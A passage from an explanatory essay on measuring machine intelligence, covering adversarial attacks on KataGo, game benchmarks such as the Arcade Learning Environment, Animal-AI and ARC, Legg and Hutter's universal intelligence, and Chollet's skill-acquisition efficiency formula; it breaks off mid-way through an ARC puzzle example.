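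The ring attack was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo for the equivalent of six years on a graphics processor. Nobody can practise like that against a human champion, so the contest was somewhat unfair. Human champions may also have strange blind spots that no opponent has had the patience to find. The defences did help, because attackers had to work harder for each win and did worse when KataGo searched longer. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks take too much computation to be practical.

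KataGo was repeatedly trained on many examples of the ring, but each time a ring of another size, or with a different group of stones inside it, worked against it again. These variations hardly matter to people, and a player can explain to a novice in a minute or two how to defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned particular rings but not the general idea, although it generalises extremely well across positions from normal games. This supports Chollet's view that a champion's rating measures skill under the usual conditions, which can change even when the rules and the board stay the same.

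### What carried over to other problems

In all these cases, it was the trained player that failed. The method that produced the player may still be useful elsewhere, and researchers may learn things from the project that help them with quite different systems. Chollet was much less convincing about the method and the lessons than about the player.

He wrote in 2019 that, to the best of his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. That changed in 2022, when DeepMind's AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's method to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The researchers turned the search into a single-player game in which each move is a step of the calculation and shorter calculations score better. For four-by-four matrices, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a procedure with 47 multiplications, compared with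 the previous best of 49, which dated from 1969. A year later AlphaDev found faster routines for sorting short lists, and engineers added them to a standard library for the C++ programming language.

AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics. It writes proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step, and a correct proof counts as a win. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into that language.

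DeepMind got these results by training new networks, not by giving a Go-playing program a mathematics problem. People had to work out how to present each problem as a game with definite moves, an automatic score and unlimited practice. When they could do this, the method was remarkably general. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was therefore better evidence that the method was general than that AlphaGo itself was, and the evidence for the method became stronger when AlphaZero learned three different games in the same way.

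OpenAI similarly used the system that had trained Five to train a robot hand entirely in simulation, and the real hand could then turn a block around in its fingers. Its researchers had expected Dota to require new algorithms, but found that they mostly needed to run an existing one on a far larger scale. Developers of reasoning models also rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, although they start from a language model. Chollet's argument that building systems like Five teaches nothing about how to achieve flexibility therefore now looks too strong.

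Starting from a language model may also affect how much a trained player can carry over to other tasks. In 2025, *Play to Generalize* reported on a model with seven billion weights that handles text and images. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on simple games such as *Snake*, in which the player steers a growing snake around a grid. The model got better at mathematics questions with pictures, although the games contained no equations or diagrams. The same year, the SPIRAL project trained a smaller language model to play a three-card version of poker against itself. The researchers reported gains of more than 8% on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, and the model did better than one that had imitated 25,000 expert games.

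DQN never showed this kind of transfer. Poker and algebra have much less in common than two versions of *Freeway*. SPIRAL's researchers think that the games strengthened habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it plays any games, and the games may only have made it apply that training more reliably. In another experiment from 2025, some models from Qwen, the family that both projects used, improved at mathematics even when researchers gave out rewards at random. A higher mathematics score after training on poker therefore does not by itself show that the model learned mathematics from poker. To show that, researchers have to compare it with a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else.

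## Could a large and varied set of games measure general intelligence?

The champions in the previous section each trained for a single game, so perhaps the mistake was testing machines on one game at a time. A program can't use chess knowledge to win at bridge or *Space Invaders*. If one system did well at hundreds of very different games, it would be harder to attribute its success to preparation for any one of them.

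### Every game a computer could run

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter took this idea as far as it goes in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed some 70 existing definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula. An agent is anything that acts, such as a program or a person pressing keys. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and numerical rewards, so it could be a game, a maze or an exam. The universal intelligence of an agent is:

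Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
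- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ is the agent's total score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence should be preferred. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that expect the simpler pattern do better on average.

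Deep Blue would score very low despite its superb chess, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learning program would score higher. Their example keeps a table of what it observed, what it did next and how much reward followed. It usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward, which is enough to exploit simple regularities in many environments.

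Legg and Hutter needed no rule against preparing for the test, because nobody could prepare a program separately for infinitely many environments. But the test can't be run, because establishing K(μ) would require ruling out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition that researchers can't apply directly to real agents.

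Even if K were computable, the measure would have two other problems. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But even ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, so which of two agents scores higher might depend on which sensible language is used. Second, Legg and Hutter left thinking time out of the measure. An agent that needed a million years for each move would get the same score as one that made the same moves instantly.

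### A random sample of games

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber tried to make the idea practical. They rejected the old hope that work on chess would help with real-world problems, and proposed using far more games, chosen at random.

The tester would need a game description language, a small programming language in which each valid text defines a game. The test would then go as follows:

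1. The tester draws a game at random. Games with short descriptions that run quickly are more likely to come up.
2. The agent gets a fixed amount of time and may spend as much of it as it likes on practice, which doesn't count towards its score.
3. The agent announces that it has finished practising, and the tester records its average result from then on.
4. The tester repeats this with more games and averages the results.

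The estimate of an agent's intelligence becomes more accurate with every game, and the tester can stop at any point. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring how much an agent improves, but an agent could raise that score by deliberately playing badly at first.

Schaul and colleagues chose games over, say, theorem proving or robotics for several reasons. A game comes with a score, so even a weak player can show some progress and a strong one has room to do better. People design most games so that beginners can learn them by playing. Computers can run many games much faster than real time; in one competition, they ran a couple of hundred rounds of *Super Mario Bros* a second. Above all, games are diverse. Poker players have to reason about hidden cards and other people's intentions, while players of a 3D shooting game have to make sense of a moving picture. Schaul and colleagues think there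 is probably a game for virtually every human mental task.

They also answered the objection that most randomly generated games would be pointless or impossible. They replied that this would hardly affect the ranking, since every agent fails the impossible games and every half-competent agent passes the trivial ones. This seems right, although the tester might have to run an enormous number of useless games to find a few that separate two good agents.

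They conceded more to the objection that the games might test only a narrow part of intelligence, because whoever designs the language for describing the games largely decides what the test measures. One existing language took two pages to define noughts and crosses, while another, made for board games, took six lines. If every extra bit halves a game's chance of selection, noughts and crosses would practically never come up in a test based on the first language.

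### Four real collections

Researchers have built several collections of games with the same aim. They differ most in how much entrants know beforehand:

| Test | What the systems face | What their builders know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | 55 old Atari games | All the games |
| General Game Playing | Mostly board games, with the rules supplied at the start | The language of the rules, but not the games |
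| General Video Game AI | Simple two-dimensional video games, usually without the rules | Practice games of the same kind, but not the test games |
| Animal-AI | 300 tasks about finding food in an arena | The arena, the objects and the kinds of task, but not the tasks |

DeepMind became known for DQN, which it tested on a collection of games called the Arcade Learning Environment. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted games that were varied, interesting and made by other people, because experimenters might choose problems that suited their own methods. They adjusted their programs on five games, then tested them on fifty others picked at random from 123 suitable ones. The programs still learned each of the fifty by playing it thousands of times, so this tested the learning methods rather than any trained player. The test exposed one weak method,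 which had done reasonably well on the five games but did much worse on the fifty.

The fifty games were decades old and anyone could play them, so the separation depended on researchers' self-restraint. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that others had applied it inconsistently. Some adjusted their methods using the whole collection, and some did so separately for each game. The Atari console also had no source of randomness, so a program could get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses while ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced a version in which the previous action sometimes repeats in place of the new one. They also added the alternative game modes in which DQN later did poorly.

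General Game Playing is older and stricter. In *General Game Playing*, Genesereth, Love and Pell (2005) announced an open competition with a $10,000 prize, which became a regular event. According to AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2010), programs would play "previously unseen games" and receive the rules of each only when they were about to play it, so their builders couldn't put in strategies for a particular game. But Schaul and colleagues observe that a program with a complete set of rules can work out good moves by reasoning, so the contest favoured reasoning over learning from experience. It also attracted rather few entrants.

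The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, withholds the rules too. Its organisers had seen entries in a long-running simulated car-racing contest become faster each year but contain more and more engineering specific to that one game. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, say the competition rests on the belief that the best way to stop such engineering is "to make it impossible". Entrants practise on public games, submit their programs and see provisional rankings on a second, private set. The final ranking comes from a third set, also private, and the organisers need new games for every contest.

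In the main version of the contest, a program can't read the rules, but it can try out actions in a simulator before choosing one. It has 40 milliseconds for each decision. A program called YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player contests held up to 2018. It contains several playing methods and a component that selects which one to use. Its builders didn't know which games it would play, but they knew what kind to expect and could equip it accordingly.

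Programs without the simulator did badly. The 2018 learning contest, which used three public games with hidden levels, had only two entries, both from the same team, and neither was clearly better than random play. The organisers also tried DQN on two of the games. It scored 0 on every hidden level of one game. In the other, it scored 61.5 on a hidden level that closely resembled a practice level, but −1 and 0.3 on the remaining two.

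The tasks in Animal-AI come from research on animals. The player is a ball that rolls around a walled arena looking for food among ramps, tunnels and boxes. For *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, such as finding the way after the lights go out or remembering that food still exists when it rolls out of sight. They kept the tasks secret until the competition ended. Entrants had to design their own training and use a single trained player for every task.

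A small experiment with mazes shows why they cared so much about secrecy. Beyret and colleagues trained one player on small, regular mazes and another in arenas with randomly placed walls, then tested both on four kinds of maze:

| Maze | Success after training on small mazes | Success after training on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Small and regular | 99% | 64% |
| Larger and regular | 78% | 70% |
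| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

If the researchers had tested only on small mazes, the first player would have looked far better at finding its way. On circular mazes, which neither player had seen, the two performed almost the same.

Halfway through the competition, the best entries passed about 40% of the hidden tasks, while people passed nearly all of them. Entries did best on tasks close to ordinary reinforcement learning problems and worst on those that required planning or keeping track of hidden objects. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the best final entries were still significantly worse than a human child in seven of the ten categories. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tested newer learning methods on 900 tasks. The original tasks were public by then, which is why Beyret and colleagues had asked anyone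 who used them after the competition to disclose how they had trained their players.

### Language models play popular games

A large language model can attempt almost any game someone describes or shows to it, without retraining. This removes the main weakness of the Atari results, where a method could look general even though each trained player knew only one game.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says they chose games because other tests have flaws. Models can memorise the answers to fixed questions, and new models soon get nearly everything right. Asking people which answer they prefer avoids these problems but makes the result subjective. A game has a clear winner, and it gets harder as the opponents improve.

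The first event was a chess tournament between eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the organisers then had each pair of models play more than 40 matches. The models received the position as text and had no chess program to consult or tool to check whether their moves were legal. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the organisers added heads-up poker and Werewolf in February 2026. Werewolf is a party game in which villagers try to work out through conversation which players are secretly werewolves. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both chess and Werewolf.

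Newer models soon overtook them at another game. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded that Gemini 3.1 Pro entered the Four in a Row table in March with a rating 199 points above Gemini 3 Pro's. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the newer model should take about 76% of the points against the older one. Such ratings compare models only with each other, so they do not show how close any model is to a good human player.

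These victories are better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's, because the same model also writes essays and computer programs. But chess, poker and Four in a Row are among the most thoroughly documented games, so the models' training data includes a great deal about them. A company that wanted a higher ranking could also generate unlimited practice games for its model.

Longer commercial games raise the same difficulty. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s, after roughly 800 hours. It played through a harness, software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions, and an independent developer kept improving the harness during the run. Google's technical report on the model describes how prior knowledge misled it. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, which the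 player has to do in a later remake, but the tea doesn't exist in the original game. The model's persistence was impressive, but it was plainly not learning *Pokémon* from scratch.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) try to draw on the variety of commercial games while keeping most of the test games secret. Ideally, they would test machines on every game people could invent and enjoy, and give machines and people the same amount of practice. As a first step, they selected 100 popular games, mainly from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries. A language model wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. This took about half an hour per game, so they can keep adding new ones. They published ten of the games and kept ninety private.

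They then compared seven models with 106 people. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes per game. The models got the same two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next actions, so most took at least 20 minutes. The best model scored 8.5% of what a typical person scored. On 30–40% of the games, the models made almost no progress. They were weakest where a game required memory, planning or working out unexplained rules. Slow reactions were probably not the main problem, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

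Very low scores have a lot of influence on the 8.5% figure, because Ying and colleagues set the typical human score on each game to 100, counted anything below 1 as 1, and took the geometric mean. A model that matched people on half the games and got nowhere on the other half would score only 10%. The gap was still real, since even where models made progress they usually reached only 10–30% of the human score. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and others of its generation, so these results are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026.

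### Does a longer list of games help?

Chollet objects that a longer list of known tasks still measures skill. For example, developers know every game in the Arcade Learning Environment, so they can spend money to make a system better at each one, as they can with chess. Doing this for fifty games takes more work than doing it for one, which gives developers a reason to look for general methods such as DQN. But once a computer can simulate all fifty games cheaply, developers can give a system practice at all of them mainly by paying for more computing time.

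The natural reply is to test systems on hidden games, and Chollet largely accepts this. He singles out Animal-AI and the General Video Game AI competition as more mature efforts because they judge systems on tasks the entrants have not seen. Hiding the games helps only to the extent that they differ from anything the builders could have prepared for. An entrant in the video game competition could write hundreds of practice games in the organisers' own description language, and Animal-AI's entrants could guess at many of the tasks from the list of categories.

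Chollet proposes turning game contests into tests of intelligence. Developers would train a system on a game such as Dota 2, and an independent examiner would then test it on related games that the developers had never seen. The new games would have to play differently, since new levels of the old game would test only local generalisation. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed to play each game well. A simpler version would give a system trained on Dota characters it had never used. Strong human players can play well with unfamiliar characters at the first attempt.

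It is harder to be sure that a game is new to a language model. Ninety of the AI GameStore games are private, but they imitate some of the most popular games in the world, and a model may have read reviews and guides for the originals. For ARC-AGI-3, the testers wrote new games. They kept some hidden so that nobody could memorise them, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026).

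Chollet and the people who built these contests therefore disagree less about games than his criticism of chess and Dota might suggest. Perez-Liebana and colleagues hid their games because they had watched entrants improve their results at a known game by engineering their systems for it, and Chollet objects to the same practice. Both care most about whether a game is new to the system and its developers.

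## How did Chollet define intelligence, and does the definition hold up?

Testers who hide their games from builders still need a way to compare a system that learns a game in ten minutes with one that needs ten thousand attempts. In 2019, Chollet proposed one by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains over a range of tasks from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Skill counts for more if the system had to generalise further to get it. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that are new to both, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

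Chollet distinguishes a learner from what it produces, which he calls a skill program. When researchers train a neural network to play a video game, the training procedure is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the learner. In his formal set-up, the learner trains by repeatedly meeting a situation, responding, getting feedback and revising its program. The last program then goes through the evaluation alone, with no further learning. Chollet freezes the program only to establish how much skill the learner has produced so far, so the evaluation isn't meant to resemble a school exam, during which a pupil goes on learning.

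### Measuring knowledge by program length

Chollet needed a single unit for built-in knowledge and practice so that he could add them together. He took it from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length, called Kolmogorov complexity, is what Legg and Hutter used to weight their environments, and Chollet writes it as H. A million digits that repeat 01 contain very little information, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it.

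One thing can also contain information about another. H(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when it can use B. A draughts program might be thousands of bits long, but someone who already has it needs only a few more bits to make a version for a larger board.

Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task well enough to satisfy the tester. Chollet defines three quantities as fractions of its length:

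- Priors: P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | learner at the start)] / H(Sol). This is the share of the solution that the learner has before training. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly affects it.
- Experience: E is the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step of training, added up over all the steps and divided by H(Sol). If the learner fails to absorb something and has to meet it again, it counts again, so a slow learner's E can be greater than 1.
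- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(Sol | training solution, learner at the start) / H(Sol). The training solution is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. GD is the share of Sol that this program and the learner's initial knowledge together leave missing.

Chollet describes generalization difficulty (GD) in words as the share of the solution that these things explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained. The rest of his argument depends on the formula's version.

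He illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line, each labelled true or false. A learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls it strange that the shortest program is not the best. It suggests this happens because, with only a few examples, a program that "cheats" by including some of the answers can be shorter than one that captures the real rule.

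### The formula

Chollet's measure of a learner's intelligence is:

I = Avg over tasks in the scope of { ω × θ × Σ over C [ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ] }

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- GD / (P + E) is the learner's efficiency on one task after one particular course of training. It is high if the task required a lot of generalisation and the learner had little relevant information to go on.
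- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that makes up a course of training. The sum includes only curricula after which the learner is good enough at the task, each weighted by its probability, p(C). A learner that succeeds half the time therefore gets about half the score.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough.
- ω is the value that the tester places on reaching that level at this task. It also puts tasks with different scoring systems on a common scale.
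- The scope is the set of tasks over which the tester takes the average.

In a second version of the formula, Chollet replaces the fixed level of skill with the highest level that the learner can reach.

In an invented example, the shortest good program for an unfamiliar board game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 of those bits, perhaps because they know about boards and taking turns, so P is 0.2 for both. They practise on the same positions. The shortest program that handles those positions perfectly, combined with what the learners knew at the start, still lacks 400 bits of the solution, so GD is 0.4.

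The quick learner learns the 800 bits it lacks the first time it sees them, so its E is 0.8. The slow learner keeps missing information and has to see it again, so its total is 3,800 bits and its E is 3.8. Both always end up equally good at the game. A third system starts with 950 of the 1,000 bits because its builders knew the game. To keep the arithmetic simple, ω and θ are both 1.

| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Score |
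|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| System built for the game | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The quick learner scores four times as high as the slow one, although a match between them would be even. The system built for the game scores lowest, although it hardly had to practise. Its priors and experience add up to the same total as the quick learner's, so it scores lower only because its generalisation difficulty is lower, since its builders left it almost nothing to work out. If they had built in all 1,000 bits, its score would be zero.

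### Why human tasks?

Somebody has to choose the scope and the values, and Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no method of searching for the best solution to a problem does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally. A method that does well on some problems must do worse on others, and Chollet thinks this applies to the human mind too.

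Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, and human bodies can do many things they did not evolve for, such as climbing Everest, but they could not function on Venus or in Jupiter's atmosphere. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a computer following a very simple rule. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, have more trouble in three and can hardly do it at all in four.

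Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's goal of one absolute scale for every possible agent. The no free lunch theorem alone doesn't refute them, because they give simple environments more weight instead of treating all problems equally. Chollet's more practical argument is stronger. He says the human range of tasks is the only one we currently know how to assess in a meaningful way.

The two measures also differ on built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter add up rewards, so an agent gains as much from already knowing what to do as from learning it quickly. An agent that started with perfect strategies for the simplest environments would score very well on their scale and very badly on Chollet's.

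Researchers could accept Chollet's idea of efficiency without the human scope. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) cites a recent proposal to measure skill acquisition without using human thinking as the reference point. That might suit someone studying octopuses or very unfamiliar machines. But Chollet wanted to measure AI's progress towards human abilities, so a human scope is reasonable for his purpose.

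### Nobody can calculate the score

Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on the shortest program for a task, which can't be identified with certainty. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* objects that generalisation difficulty therefore seems impossible to calculate. This is correct, but Chollet never expected exact scores. He hoped researchers would find approximations, and planned to compare an estimate of each ARC task's generalisation difficulty with how hard people found the task. A lack of correlation would count against his measure.

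The ARC Prize Foundation has since used program length in a rougher way. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it checked whether each new game was different enough from the others by looking for a single program that could solve two games. If that program was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were considered probably too similar. This test is lenient, because if each separate solution took 100 lines, the games would fail only if one program could solve both in 100 lines or fewer, which is likely only for very similar games.

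*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* avoids the problem by building tasks from a known set of rules. The researchers make a task harder by leaving more of the rules out of training, so they can measure difficulty by counting the missing rules. They place most of their levels within local generalisation and describe the hardest as a small step towards broad generalisation. Counting is easy partly because the designers of such a world already know everything that can happen in it.

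Approximations like these can help testers choose tasks, and they don't need an exact formula to tell a quick learner from a program full of stored answers. But they could not use the formula to determine which of two similar systems was more intelligent. The answer might depend on the choice of programming language, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, or on how hard someone had searched for shorter programs.

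### Is pretraining more like evolution or practice?

Language models learn from far more text than people do. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. At 100 trillion, a model gets 500,000 times as much as a person. But people also inherit the results of evolution, and if those amount to a vast prior, the comparison is unfair to the model.

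Chollet argues that evolution passes on very little information, because it can only record things that affected survival and reproduction and stayed the same for a very long time. People share most of this inheritance with other primates. He also distinguishes inherited knowledge, such as the expectation that objects don't suddenly vanish, from inherited ways of learning. In his view, a tester should allow for the knowledge, but the ways of learning are part of the intelligence being measured. His formula doesn't fully separate the two, because the learner's starting state includes its learning method, and any help that method gives with a particular task counts as a prior.

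In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the AI researcher called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system the kind of start that evolution gives an animal. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth, so it doesn't learn everything from experience. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to give people a method for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that a model picks up knowledge in pretraining but also develops general procedures for learning and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep these procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core".

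In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Patel that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and individual learning, since a model starts with random weights while a brain starts with much of its structure in place. Models also adapt to their input without changing their weights, and Amodei placed this between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel asked why companies then build training environments to teach models to use particular office programs. Amodei answered that the varied practice is meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill.

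Pretraining belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula even if we call it "evolution". The relevant part of the training text counts as experience if the tester starts counting before pretraining, while whatever the model has retained counts as a prior if the tester starts afterwards. The score can differ a great deal depending on the starting point, because repetition adds to experience but not to priors.

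The number of tokens is also a poor measure of either quantity, since only relevant information counts. A model may have read a lot about French history, but that will hardly help it solve a puzzle about coloured squares. The ratio of 500,000 therefore greatly exaggerates the model's advantage on such a puzzle, though it is a fairer comparison for learning to write English.

The size of the genome doesn't settle the matter for people either. DNA has four letters, so each carries two bits, and the three billion letters of the human genome need only about 750 megabytes, even less than Patel said. But that is still six billion bits, while the solution to a small puzzle might take a few thousand. Evolution could have supplied most of what a person needs for that puzzle, even though it could not have supplied a finished brain. Since nobody can measure such priors directly, Chollet recommends tasks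 for which people and machines can start with roughly the same relevant knowledge.

### Thinking costs nothing

Suppose a system tries a billion possible programs on three examples before finding one that works, while a person sees the answer in ten seconds from the same examples. Chollet's formula doesn't count the billion attempts, because they added no new information about the task.

Chollet was aware of this. He wrote that researchers might add computing, time, energy and risk to the formula, but he left them out because he thought efficient use of information was the most useful goal for AI research at the time. He also pointed out that using information efficiently often saves energy and reduces risk. For example, an animal that learns about a predator from one encounter faces less danger than one that needs ten.

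*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) instead proposes measuring intelligence as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning, in bits per joule. *ARC-AGI-3* combines data, time, computing and risk into a count of the actions a player takes, but a model can reason for any length of time between actions without lowering its score. There is no obvious way to convert bits of experience into joules, so the simplest remedy is probably to report computing cost as a separate number.

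### Does it matter how a system got its skill?

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, worries that a definition based on learning efficiency could draw effort away from making systems better at useful tasks. Someone who needs an operation, for example, wants a skilled surgeon and doesn't much care how many years the training took. Chen also argues that the definition has strange consequences. Children learn better than adults, so people would become less intelligent as they grew up. AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, so they would be far more intelligent than people.

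The point about memorising overlooks generalisation difficulty. If a task only requires the learner to repeat what it has stored, generalisation difficulty is close to zero, and so is the score. The point about age is harder to dismiss. Adults learn many things faster than children, but often because they already know something similar, and Chollet's formula discounts that advantage. An experienced doctor who quickly grasps a new treatment would get little credit for it. Chollet can reply that psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, a person's acquired knowledge and skills. He is trying to measure the fluid kind. That is a sensible choice, but it leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

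Chen also imagines two students, one who learns faster until both have mastered 90% of a subject and one who learns faster after that. Chollet requires the tester to fix a level of skill before comparing learners, and the ranking of these two students could depend on the level chosen. A claim that one system is more intelligent than another is therefore incomplete without the tasks and the level of skill used to compare them.

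*Intelligence as Useful Structure* argues that a trained system that has stopped learning has no acquisition efficiency but may still be intelligent. The paper therefore measures what a system already has separately from how efficiently it gains more. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) goes further, arguing that researchers should measure how a model's success declines as tasks get harder, and that assuming a hidden quantity called intelligence adds nothing. This measurement may be enough for a user with a known set of tasks. But the same results could come from general ability or from practice on those tasks, and anyone predicting how the model will handle something new needs to know which.

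The disagreement affects claims about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked whether five families of definitions support the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance-based definitions supported it. The economic definitions gave no clear answer, and the other three families, including Chollet's, did not support it. Newer systems might change those verdicts, but the definitions would still measure different things.

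Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. This view seems about right. The definition works well for the ability to learn new things, and the objections show mainly that it should not replace measures of what a system can already do.

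### What a test would need

Chollet's requirements for a test to replace games match the parts of the formula, which also calls for rules about scope and skill:

| Part of the definition | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| Scope | State what range of tasks the test covers, and include only tasks that everyone in the comparison could learn |
| Skill | Fix a level that everyone can reach, and compare how much experience each needs to reach it |
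| Priors | List all the knowledge that the tasks assume, and keep to what people have from birth or early infancy, without language, learned symbols such as arrows, or familiar games |
| Experience | Allow no more practice than a person would need, and avoid tasks for which developers can generate endless examples |
| Generalisation difficulty | Use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and say how far they differ from the practice tasks |

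Chollet also wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Read strictly, this would exclude every large language model, since all of them know English and much else. ARC Prize tests them anyway, and its own warning is narrower, covering AI systems that have extensive task-specific knowledge that people lack. This is closer to the formula, in which irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, but testers then have to find out what a model already knows about their puzzles.

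The original ARC followed only some of these rules. It gave every system the same few examples of each task and marked the answer right or wrong, so it held experience fixed instead of measuring how much experience a system needed. Chollet suggested a more direct method, in which the system would ask for new examples of a task, answer them and get feedback until it could reliably solve any further example. Its score would depend on how much feedback that took.

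## How does an ARC puzzle work, and what is meant to stop memorisation?

In an ARC puzzle, or task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule from these examples and use it to produce the missing output for another input. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both use this format.

A grid can be from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Tasks in the 2019 collection have 3.3 examples on average and usually one test input, though a few have two or three. Chollet kept the format close to that of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern, but ARC offers no options. The solver has to decide the size of the answer grid and colour every cell. Guessing hardly ever works, because even a 3 by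 3 grid has a billion possible colourings.

An answer counts only if every cell is right, so a grid with one wrong cell out of 900 gets no credit. A solver must answer all of a task's test inputs correctly to get credit for the task, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input. ARC Prize (2025) allows two, for both people and machines, because some tasks are ambiguous by design and others may contain mistakes.

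### A small example

This invented puzzle has two examples and one test input. The letters stand for blue, red and green cells, and the dots for black ones.

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
input          output   input          output   input
B B . . . .    B B      . . R R .    R R      . G . . B B
B . . R . G    B .      . . . . R .    . R      . G . . . B
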